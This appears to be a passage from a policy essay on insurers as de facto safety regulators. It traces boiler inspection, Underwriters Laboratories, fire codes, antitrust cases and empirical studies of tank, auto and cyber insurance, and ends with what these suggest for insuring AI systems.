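An owner with $4,000 of coverage was mostly buying inspection. In Hartford's early years, when it charged 1 to 1.5 percent of the coverage, that owner paid $40 to $60. The average rate later fell below 1 percent, but by then owners were buying far more coverage per boiler, and a boiler with a larger policy cost no more to inspect. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that boilers had become safer.

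The formula does not depend on the condition of the boilers, so an owner who repaired a cracked plate would not get a discount. The insurer's influence came from deciding whether to cover the boiler, and from the owner's wish to avoid an explosion. This differs from schedule rating and from the discounts AIUC's chief executive has in mind. Withholding coverage instead of adjusting the premium makes sense if a defect is so serious that the insurer wants it repaired, however much the owner would pay to leave it alone.

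Hartford was a stock company, so investor ownership alone cannot explain why stock fire insurers inspected so little. Boiler owners in effect paid Hartford separately for each boiler it inspected. A safer boiler therefore did not reduce the income that paid for the inspectors, whereas a safer mill could reduce a fire agent's commission.

### Brockton and the boiler code

Boiler insurers could not rely on past claims to price the worst accidents, such as the simultaneous explosion of 36 boilers in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. Fitch compared predicting such disasters to predicting earthquakes and concluded that good inspection was the best protection.

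An explosion and fire at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 killed 58 people and injured 117 others. Fitch counted it among the worst disasters in the history of boiler underwriting. Massachusetts adopted statewide boiler rules in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with its first boiler code, the 1914 edition, which states could then write into law.

Unlike an insurance policy, a boiler code can set requirements for materials and design before anyone builds the boiler, when a weak seam is still cheap to avoid. Once a state adopts the code, it also binds owners who buy no insurance. That matters because explosions, which Fitch noted had thrown some boilers half a mile, can kill people who had no say in whether the owner was insured.

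### Did inspection prevent explosions?

The best figures on the insurers' work are counts of defects, which Fitch took from *The Locomotive*, Hartford's magazine. Inspectors found 1,685,920 defects between 1906 and 1915 and classed 184,240 of them as dangerous. In 1915 they found 3,371 fractured plates and heads and 1,489 overloaded safety valves. Fitch concluded that finding and correcting such defects had probably prevented some disastrous explosions.

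Inspections almost certainly prevented some explosions, but we cannot tell how many from the figures. Some dangerous boilers would have run for years without exploding, and some owners would have found the fault themselves. The number of dangerous defects found rose from 15,116 in 1906 to 22,077 in 1915, which could mean that boilers were getting worse, that inspectors were more thorough, or that there were more insured boilers to inspect. Fitch also says that inspection reduces losses relative to premiums, but gives no figures.

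A better test would compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same type, age and use. Even then, owners who pay for inspection may be more careful than those who don't, so insured boilers could have fewer explosions even if insurers prevented none. Comparing rates over time would also make it hard to isolate the insurers' effect, because boilermakers were changing their materials and designs while states were passing new laws.

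The closest thing to a comparison in Fitch's paper is railway locomotives, whose boilers were mostly uninsured and had a very bad record. That record is weak evidence for insurance, because locomotives work under different conditions from factory boilers. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, began to require its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Explosions then became noticeably rarer, although most of the boilers were still uninsured. Fitch had only a year or two of statistics, but they suggest that inspection can work without an insurer, provided that someone else has the power to insist on repairs.

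## Underwriters Laboratories and the fire codes

Hartford's inspectors could return to the same boiler year after year, but no insurer could keep inspecting every switch and length of wire in a city, and builders hid most of the wiring behind walls. Insurers instead paid engineers to test a sample of an electrical product and then check that the factory kept making the same product.

By the early 1890s, insurers saw fire losses rising in the buildings they considered safest, and they came to suspect electricity. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916) cites an insurance journal that counted 121 electrical fires in 1890, with losses of $1.2 million, and 750 in 1900, with losses of $6.4 million. An insurers' bureau counted 2,650 such fires in the year to April 1900, so the journal evidently missed most of them, and part of the rise may reflect better reporting. Brearley wrote his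 friendly account with the endorsement of the stock insurers' National Board of Fire Underwriters.

### Merrill's laboratory

William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations for Boston's fire insurers. He urged them to test equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories, fire insurers then considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where miles of new wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. Two insurers' associations in Chicago brought Merrill in to inspect the fair, and insurers covered it at least partly because of his work.

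After the fair, Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he had two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organizations. On 24 March 1894 he issued his first test report, on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it neither burned nor absorbed water. Merrill found that it did not burn but did absorb water, so he rejected it as electrical insulation.

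The laboratory's later work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and the fibres proved deadly to people who inhaled them. Fire insurers had much less reason to ask how asbestos affected the lungs than whether it burned.

In 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The National Board began to contribute, and in 1901 the laboratory became a corporation, Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

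### From a coil of wire to a label

A manufacturer of rubber-covered wire first filed a description of the product, and UL told it how many samples to send. Engineers stripped off the outer braid and measured the thickness of the rubber under a microscope. They then ground the rubber into shreds for chemical tests, which indicated how long the insulation would last. When testing fire hose, they stretched the rubber lining until it snapped and raised the water pressure until the hose burst. In 1916 the average investigation took a month.

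The engineers also needed a written standard for the quality of the rubber, and manufacturers argued with the insurers over it for five years. In May 1912 George Babb, the National Board's president, announced that the two sides had settled the dispute and that the manufacturers now supported labels and factory inspections. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints his speech.

A good result in the laboratory was still only a recommendation. A council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance men, had to approve it. UL then sent a bulletin to insurers and added the wire to its published list, which it had first issued in 1898 according to Wernick (updated 2018), in *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.*

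Merrill thought the next stage, inspection at the factory, mattered most. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints Merrill's May 1914 address to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire safety standards. "A laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient," he told its members. A manufacturer could submit good wire for testing and then sell bad wire, or let quality slip when a competitor cut prices. Sixty percent of UL's work therefore took place outside its laboratories. Its inspectors worked at about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary, and labeled only goods that matched the approved sample. They had used 40 million labels in the previous year, up from 30 million the year before that.

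UL also bought goods on the open market so that manufacturers could not prepare a special batch for the test. Its inspectors now visit factories unannounced for the same reason. In some industries, UL retested products that customers had used for months or years. Each manufacturer then received a table of everyone's failure rates, with letters in place of competitors' names, so it could see whether it was falling behind.

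Some manufacturers cheated. Brearley describes one who peeled the labels off approved goods, stuck them on inferior ones and submitted the good batch again. The inspectors secretly initialled the samples and caught him when the same goods came back. UL withdrew its approval and told him he could return only if he kept two of its inspectors in his factory.

After an electrician installed the wire, an inspector from the city or the local insurers' board examined the work. Inspectors could not analyse the rubber on site, so they relied on the label and then checked what the laboratory could not test, such as whether the wire was thick enough for the current. Legal approval belongs to the public authority that enforces the rules, and in 1913 UL replaced "approved" with "Listed and Inspected" on its labels.

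The insurance benefit went to the building's owner. Under schedule rating, an owner with defective wiring could pay more for coverage, and some insurers would refuse to cover the building. Brearley does not say how much money labelled wire saved anyone. The wire manufacturer benefited through sales, because important customers were becoming reluctant to buy unlabelled goods.

Households put much less pressure on manufacturers. Electric irons were introduced in 1912 and became popular even though early models often started fires. According to Wernick, UL did not list one until 1926, after a manufacturer had added automatic temperature control.

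### When manufacturers' fees replaced insurers' money

UL charged manufacturers long before it stopped taking money from insurers. In his 1912 speech, Babb said that the National Board had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers paid their share of the operating expenses. Brearley described a larger role for the insurers in 1916, writing that the Board provided UL's chief financial support and ran it "at a large annual deficit".

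Merrill objected to such claims. He complained to the Board about press notices of large annual contributions from the office of its general manager, Wilbur Mallalieu, and warned that UL's published accounts would contradict them. Mallalieu also wrote the introduction to Brearley's book, so Merrill and Babb are probably more reliable sources. Merrill put the insurers' total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars. It seems likely that insurers paid mainly to build the laboratory, and that fees covered most of its running costs by 1912.

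The formal break came in 1917 according to UL's history, or about 1916 according to Wernick. In *Behind the U.L. Label* (Popular Electronics, 1955), E. D. Morgan reported that charges to manufacturers were the only funding for the work, although the National Board still sponsored UL.

Lawsuits gave the insurers one reason to step back. In December 1911 a fire hose manufacturer sued the National Board, alleging that it had damaged the company's business and was a monopoly in restraint of trade. According to Babb, the Board had never been in a lawsuit before. C. F. Shallcross, another of its officials, later wrote to Merrill that the Board needed to be kept out of disputes over wire, hose and acetylene equipment.

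A laboratory funded by manufacturers' fees has an incentive to please them. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, which reduced this incentive but did not remove it, because only products that passed went on to need labels and factory inspections, which manufacturers also paid for. About half of products passed in this period, which suggests strict testing, though the figure comes from UL itself.

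Insurers kept much of their control over UL after they stopped funding it. The western manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938, and insurance men still sat on the councils that approved its findings. They had an interest in strict tests because their companies would pay for the fires if UL labelled bad wire. Manufacturers that had passed the tests shared this interest, since a label that anyone could get would not help them sell wire.

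UL was less detached from its customers than it claimed. According to its history, the organization was proud that it did not act as a consulting engineer for products that failed. But Brearley watched an inventor return with an improved stove-pipe fitting after several failed tests, and noted that the inspectors gave him valuable advice free of charge. Such advice makes products safer, but the inspectors then end up judging their own suggestions.

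### How insurers' rules became city law

Good wire can still start a fire if an electrician runs too much current through it, so insurers also needed rules for installation. The National Board drew up an electrical code in 1892, after an emergency meeting of insurance inspectors. Other groups had their own rules, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on a single National Electrical Code. The Board printed 30,000 copies of a revised edition and campaigned for cities to adopt it. By April 1901, 125 municipal governments were enforcing it for both insured and uninsured owners.

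Engineers from the stock insurers who had seen how well sprinklers worked in the factory mutuals' mills founded the NFPA in 1896. They wrote standards for sprinklers first, then for fire doors, pumps, hoses and hydrants. The association could not afford to print the standards, so the National Board did, distributing as many as 400,000 copies in one year. The NFPA took over the electrical code in 1911. In 1914 the three organizations agreed that UL alone would judge whether a device was technically suitable. They remained close, however, and Merrill had been president of the NFPA.

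Publishing a standard did not ensure that anyone followed it. When Baltimore burned in 1904, fire engines arrived by train from New York but could work only along the waterfront, because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Around 1910 a speaker at an NFPA meeting pointed out that the country's fire losses were still rising. The members concluded that their standards were sound but that the public was not applying them. They had an interest in that conclusion because they had written the standards, but Baltimore's hydrants are some evidence for it.

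Building rules met more political resistance. In the 1890s, a model law that the insurers supported failed in the New York legislature because members from Buffalo, Jamestown and several small cities wanted exemptions. In 1905 the National Board published a model building code and sent it free to officials in every city of at least 5,000 people. A city could copy the text without hiring its own experts.

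### Grading cities

Property owners can install fire doors, but they cannot provide public infrastructure such as water mains. After the Baltimore fire, the National Board sent engineers to study the fire defences of whole cities. According to Brearley, by May 1906 the Board had studied 55 cities at a cost of $183,635 and had persuaded 42 cities to spend more than $37 million on improvements.

The engineers tested hydrants in groups, because four hydrants on the same main might each work well alone but fail together. They ran fire engines at full power, examined the alarm system and mapped the districts where a fire could spread. Their report went to insurers, city officials and the local press. Starting in 1914, an engineer would return a few months after the report to ask what the city had done in response.

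The engineers warned in October 1905 that San Francisco had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". The city burned six months later, after an earthquake broke the water mains. In Minneapolis, they identified a department store without sprinklers as the danger in its block and predicted that a fire would not cross the street to the south. The store burned in 1911, and the protected buildings nearby survived. These predictions are impressive, but Brearley chose them after the fires and does not say how many cities received similar warnings and never had a great fire.

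Insurers did not always use the reports. When news of the San Francisco fire arrived, the president of one large insurer had to borrow a copy because he had mislaid his own. He admitted that his company would have saved a vast sum if it had reduced its coverage in the city.

In 1916 the National Board turned the inspections into a formal grade. It gave each city up to 5,000 points for deficiencies, with the most for water supply and the fire department, and sorted cities into ten classes by their totals. Local rating organizations used the classes to help set premiums, so a better fire service could lower premiums throughout the city. The Insurance Services Office, an industry data company, still grades American communities from 1 to 10, and since the 1990s it has also graded how well they enforce their building codes.

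In a hypothetical town with 20,000 insured buildings and an average annual premium of $30, a new pumping station would cost $40,000 a year. If the station moves the town into a better class and premiums fall by 10 percent, owners save an average of $3 each, or $60,000 in total. No single owner would pay for the station, but the mayor can ask every owner to pay $2 more in tax to save $3 on insurance. The grade gives the town a financial reason to improve its fire protection before it has had a great fire.

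### What government added

Cities had legal power that insurers lacked. An insurer could raise an owner's premium or refuse coverage, but a city could forbid the electricity company to connect the building. Federal rules came much later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) incorporated the National Electrical Code into its rules in the early 1970s. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972, can order recalls of dangerous household goods, including those with a UL label.

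Since 1988, OSHA has also recognized private laboratories whose certification employers can rely on for electrical equipment at work. To qualify, a laboratory must have competent staff and suitable equipment, carry out follow-up inspections at factories where the products require it, and be independent of the companies that make, sell or use the products. OSHA audits the laboratories after recognizing them. UL is one of several recognized laboratories, so a manufacturer can now choose another, and OSHA's audits provide some of the oversight that insurers once provided from inside UL.

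Local governments still turn voluntary standards into law. Brady (2023) reports in *129 Years* that New York City's council voted unanimously in 2023 to require that powered mobility devices sold, leased or rented in the city be certified to UL standards by an accredited laboratory. Brady heads UL Research Institutes and presents the law as an achievement of the UL organizations. They also gain business from it, since one writes the standards and another sells testing.

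### When competitors controlled the standard

Plaintiffs made complaints similar to the hose manufacturer's of 1911 in three later cases that reached the US Supreme Court. One plaintiff, Radiant Burners, made a gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and burner manufacturers, tested the burner twice and refused its seal of approval both times. Radiant claimed that the tests followed no objective standard, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities had agreed not to supply gas for unapproved burners.

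Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The Court held that an agreement to withhold gas, if Radiant could prove one, would violate antitrust law even though it hurt only one small company. The Court objected to the alleged refusal to supply gas because without gas no customer could use the burner, whatever they thought of the test. It did not decide whether the burner was safe.

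*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a dispute over the society's boiler code. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. In 1971 it won a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the code subcommittee responsible for such devices, and the subcommittee's chairman was a vice-president of Hartford Steam Boiler. The two men helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay met the code. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the answer himself. His reply implied that the delay was dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it against Hydrolevel.

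The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The two men had appeared to speak with its authority, and the Court thought the society was in the best position to prevent such abuse. Hartford had settled before the trial. Its vice-president's involvement is a problem for the theory that an insurer's interest in fewer explosions will prevent abuse of a standard.

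The third case concerned a 1980 vote by the NFPA's members on whether the National Electrical Code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. Allied Tube, the country's largest manufacturer of steel conduit, worked with other steel companies to recruit 230 new members, including a sales director's wife and employees with no connection to electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

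In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected Allied Tube's defence that it had only been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, which antitrust law permits. The NFPA was a private association whose members included competitors, and its decision hurt the plastic manufacturer even before any city acted on it. The Court noted that UL would normally not list a product the code excluded, that many insurers would not cover buildings that departed from the code, and that many inspectors and contractors would not use such a product. These practices had made the code more effective, but they also made it very valuable to win the NFPA vote, which was decided by four votes.

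None of the three decisions forbids competitors to write safety standards together. In *Allied Tube*, the Court accepted that private standards can help buyers if experts judge products on their merits under procedures that keep out bias. Insurers have a partial federal antitrust exemption under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, but it does not cover boycotts. Sharing loss data carries less legal risk for them than agreeing not to insure anyone who lacks a particular certificate.

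### Why the system suited electrical goods

A coil of wire keeps the same design after it leaves the factory, whereas an AI agent's underlying model may change. Age and misuse can damage wire, but UL could test for both, and factory inspectors could make sure that new coils matched earlier ones.

In 1914, after a year of experience with a second laboratory in New York, Merrill reported that UL's tests of switches, sockets and fuses gave identical results there and in Chicago. This consistency meant that a manufacturer whose product failed could not blame the choice of laboratory, and an insurer in Boston could rely on a test it had not seen.

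Electrical fires were common enough for engineers to learn from them what to test for. In 1900 a National Board committee estimated that about 8,000 electrical fires a year each cost less than $1,000. The Board's electrical bureau published many cases, including a blown fuse that set fire to bagging in a cotton mill, two irons left on overnight in a tailor's shop, and a broken lamp in a window display. Engineers could develop a test from such a case within months, without waiting for a catastrophe.

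Finally, the insurers shared the cost of a laboratory whose published lists any of them could use. Merrill said insurers had contributed a quarter of a million dollars. Divided equally among the 129 companies that belonged to the National Board in 1901, that comes to less than $2,000 each.

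## Whether insurance lowers losses: fuel tanks, drivers and cybersecurity

Fitch's figures on boiler inspection had no good comparison group. In other fields, changes in the law and insurers' own programs have sometimes created one by leaving similar people or companies with different insurance terms or no insurance. Some of the resulting studies found that insurance made people more careful, and others found the opposite.

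### Leaking fuel tanks

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency told owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them gas stations, to prove that they could pay to clean up a leak and compensate neighbours. An owner could buy $1 million of private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds, financed mostly by fuel taxes. Owners typically paid the fund $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or rusting steel.

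By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 every tank owner there needed private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether basing premiums on risk leads to fewer leaks.

Private insurers charged far more for tanks that were likely to corrode. One large insurer's rates in 2004 ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for the oldest single-walled ones, and a previous leak added 10 to 20 percent. At those rates, a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, which Yin and colleagues estimate would cost the owner about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would bear the same cost but save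 nothing on the fee.

| State | Insurance after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and, at $125,000 each, $400 million in avoided clean-up costs.

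Stations closed at about the same rate in all three states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier. About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from these closures, and the other half came from lower leak rates at stations that stayed open. Michigan stations that operated throughout the period reduced their number of tanks by 16 percent. Similar stations in Illinois kept almost all of theirs, and the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31 percent.

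The main weakness is that Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. A federal deadline at the end of 1998 required owners in all three states to protect old tanks against corrosion or close them, which would have prevented more leaks where there were more old tanks. One way to allow for this is to assume that, without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, to 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. Private insurance would then still have had a large effect, preventing roughly 2,000 leaks over the eight years, or about 0.9 per 100 sites rather than 1.5.

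Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did. The fine for failing to report was $11,000 a day, inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers normally tested the soil before buying a site. It is harder to rule out the effect of some other change in Michigan around 1995, because Michigan was the only one of the three states to switch. Nine more states later closed their funds to new claims, and Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study there.

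### Drivers with a tracking device

A car insurer can observe its customers' behaviour directly. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking. Volunteers got an immediate discount averaging 4.6 percent, and their later premiums depended on how they had driven. At renewal, they saved about 7 percent on average.

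The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared volunteers' claims during monitoring with their claims afterwards, and subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same period. Volunteers had 23 percent fewer claims while they were monitored. Monitoring lasted only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months would reduce claims by about 30 percent.

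That figure applies only to volunteers, who may find it easier than others to drive more carefully. Between 10 and 20 percent of new customers completed the program. If 15 percent complete it and have 30 percent fewer claims, claims among all new customers fall by less than 5 percent, and only for six months. *Buying Data from Consumers* is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

Volunteers' claims rose again once the device was gone. They had already earned their discount, so they had less reason to keep driving carefully. An insurer that tests an AI system once a year might have the same problem if the insured company takes special care only before the test.

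The driving scores predicted later claims even though volunteers drove more carefully than usual while monitored. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60 percent fewer claims than unmonitored customers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more. A short test can therefore help an insurer set prices even if it has no lasting effect on behaviour.

Jin and Vasserman also modelled a rule requiring the insurer to publish its monitoring data. In their simulation, the insurer has less reason to pay for the data, so it monitors fewer drivers and consumers are worse off. Abraham and Schwarcz similarly object that insurers won't pay for safety research if their rivals can copy it.

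### When coverage increased harm

Everyone in the tank and driver studies had coverage of some kind, so neither study shows that having insurance is safer than having none. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) addresses that question more directly by examining how car insurance and the laws around it affect driving and road deaths. Between 1970 and 1998, many American states made car insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability for an accident.

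Cohen and Dehejia used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A simple comparison could mislead because people may buy more insurance where the roads are more dangerous. They therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how many people have insurance but should affect road deaths only through insurance. They found that insurance increased deaths. They found that no-fault laws did too, by about 6 percent according to the abstract and about 10 percent according to NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the same research. The method would give the wrong answer if those factors were linked to deaths in another way, for instance if states changed their insurance and traffic laws together.

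*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum coverage drivers must buy. This is only an association, but it fits the idea that people with more coverage take less care.

Car insurers penalize accidents. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study raised premiums by 10 to 50 percent after a claim. But its average customer paid $380 for six months of liability coverage, so even a 50 percent increase would add $190 every six months. An uninsured driver with a house and savings could lose far more by seriously injuring someone.

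China's environmental liability insurance policies took effect in stages, which allowed a similar test for companies. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared companies before and after adoption with others not yet affected. Companies put significantly less effort into treating water pollution once the policies applied to them. Less treatment does not necessarily mean more pollution, though, because a company might treat less waste water because it produces less.

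The Chinese city of Shenzhen required electroplating and circuit board manufacturers to buy pollution liability insurance. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared these companies with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. The rule reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per company per year, or 72 percent. But only about half of the companies obeyed it, and those that bought insurance committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't.

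These two findings are compatible. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that companies expected their future premiums to depend on their past violations, so even those without a policy had a reason to improve their records. Buying a policy then made companies somewhat less careful. Officials may also have watched these industries more closely after introducing the rule, which would explain some of the 72 percent without insurance.

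### Why some insurance worked

The successful premiums depended on something the insurer could check and the customer could change. Insurers could check a tank's age and construction in records, and engineers knew that both affected the risk of leaks. Yin and colleagues cite a study of several hundred Californian sites in which more than 75 percent of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. The driving device measured behaviour that most drivers could improve immediately. A driver's age and postcode also help an insurer predict accidents, but basing premiums on them doesn't encourage safer driving.

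The discount also has to exceed the cost of the precaution. The discount was larger than the cost of replacing old tanks a year early, but a discount half that size would not have been.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of comparison. Yin and colleagues compared private insurance with a fund that charged everyone the same, which is close to the flat premium that left Medlow with no reason to test. Their result is good evidence that insurance improves safety more when it is priced by risk. To show a net regulatory effect in Trout's sense, they would have needed a comparison with a state where owners had no insurance.

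Insured tank owners in Michigan may well have taken more care than uninsured ones would have, because many gas stations are small businesses that a large clean-up could bankrupt. Car owners with assets to lose, by contrast, had more reason to be careful without insurance.

### The plan for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance more closely than tank insurance does, because it covers complicated software that changes constantly. It grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in the United States to make companies report breaches of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, and insurers began selling coverage for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims. Insurers later added coverage for other problems,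 including ransomware, software that locks a company's data until the company pays the attacker.

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable in Washington on how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would make computer networks safer, as they had made buildings safer with sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then require those measures or offer discounts for them. They could also update their requirements at each annual renewal, while a new regulation might take years.

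The cyber insurance market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never worked out which security measures deserved a discount. A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums steeply. If they had been learning from claims, as the roundtable's participants expected, they should have been better prepared.

### Questionnaires, controls and prices

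A company applying for cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about its security. The insurer might ask whether the company encrypts its data, installs software updates regularly and has a plan for responding to an attack. It will probably ask about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone.

A truthful answer can still be misleading. A company may use multi-factor authentication for almost everyone but forget a few old accounts, and an attacker needs only one of them. Another may encrypt its data badly. An insurer would have to test the network to find such mistakes, and testing takes time and expertise. An insurer competing for customers in a fast-growing market has little reason to run such tests.

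Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. A hospital that spends heavily on security would pay about the same as a careless hospital of the same size. That can work for the insurer, because large hospitals as a group may have predictable losses, but it gives neither hospital a financial reason to improve its security.

Insurers also sometimes refuse to cover companies that lack particular security controls, much as Hartford Steam Boiler could refuse to insure a dangerous boiler. But Hartford sent inspectors, while a cyber insurer that relies on a questionnaire has only the customer's word that the control is in place.

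### Has cyber insurance improved security?

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance has done little to strengthen companies' security. They describe convincingly how insurers set prices, but they do not compare the security of insured companies with that of similar uninsured ones. Their conclusion is stronger for discounts than for required controls, which might have prevented attacks even though insurers did not account for them when setting premiums.

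Trout argues that insurers have recently begun to overcome the problem of judging customers' security. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through partnerships with cloud providers that already hold much of the information they need. They also broadly agree on which controls to require, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack).

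Continuous scanning improves on an annual form because it can find an unprotected system that the customer has forgotten about, and it gives the customer a reason to stay careful between renewals. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study became less careful when monitoring stopped, so a device that stayed in the car might have had a more lasting effect. Scanning is less likely to show whether staff would follow the response plan during an attack.

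Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. That is plausible for companies that could not get coverage without it, but attacks also gave companies a good reason to adopt it, and the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed. CSIS is more sceptical, saying that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify customers' claims about their security.

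Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable and that its loss ratios are well controlled. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays $75 million in claims has a ratio of 75 percent. If it raises premiums by half and nothing else changes, the ratio falls to 50 percent, even though no attacks have been prevented. Premiums rose after the ransomware losses, so a low ratio is poor evidence of better security. Trout uses it to make a narrower point, that company size, economic sector and scale of deployment are good enough for setting prices overall.

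Both sides have some stake in the debate. Trout works for AIUC, and Schwarcz and Abraham had already published a critique of insurers as regulators.

Insurers' claims records could help settle the matter. But simply comparing customers with and without multi-factor authentication would have the same problem as comparing insured and uninsured boilers, because the more careful companies would probably have fewer incidents anyway.

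A better comparison would use policy renewal dates. If an insurer started requiring multi-factor authentication for policies that renew from 1 January, a company that renewed in December wouldn't have to comply for almost a year, while a similar company that renewed in January would have to comply immediately. If the January group had fewer attacks from February to November, the requirement probably helped. The insurer would also have to count the companies that left rather than comply. Otherwise it might only be selecting safer customers, as the New England factory mutuals partly did. Insurers and brokers hold most of the data for such a study and would benefit commercially from a favourable result, so outside researchers should be able to check it.

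### From cyber insurance to AI

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance for three main reasons. The first is a lack of useful data. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Public records of AI accidents also depend largely on voluntary reports, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their failures. Insurers may not collect the details if they fear that victims' lawyers could obtain them. Even complete records would soon be out of date because the technology changes quickly.

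The second reason is that AI systems are at least as hard to assess as computer networks. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 Accenture survey in which only 20 percent of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. They also cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those companies, 97 percent had no controls on who could use their AI systems and what the systems could reach.

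The IBM figure could support the opposite conclusion. If almost every breached company lacked access controls, an insurer would know what to require first, provided that other companies lacked them less often. Access controls would be a very promising condition for coverage if only 40 percent of the other companies lacked them, but if that share was also 97 percent, the figure would not be evidence that they prevent breaches. An insurer could find the share by asking all its customers, as long as it checked their answers.

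The third reason is accumulation risk. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could affect a large share of a cyber insurer's customers at once, whatever their industry or country. Many cyber insurers have responded by limiting how much coverage they sell and by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. They then have no financial reason to prevent the excluded losses, which are among the largest. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set similar limits and exclusions, because AI companies and their customers depend on a small number of underlying models.

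Trout accepts that fast-changing technology makes AI difficult to insure, but he thinks the comparison with cyber is too pessimistic. Many AI failures are accidents, not the work of criminals who adapt to defeat new precautions. Insurers can also cheaply red-team a working AI system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. They then don't have to wait for claims to learn about the risk, as long as failures in the test predict losses in use.

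Schwarcz and Wolff agree that accidents could in theory be easier to predict than attacks. They note that a few insurers have sold guarantees for years of how well an AI system will perform a narrow task. They doubt that such guarantees will extend to broader safety risks, where the systems and their uses keep changing. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, from general liability to cyber, whereas most cyber losses now fall under one. That makes it harder for any one team of underwriters to build expertise.

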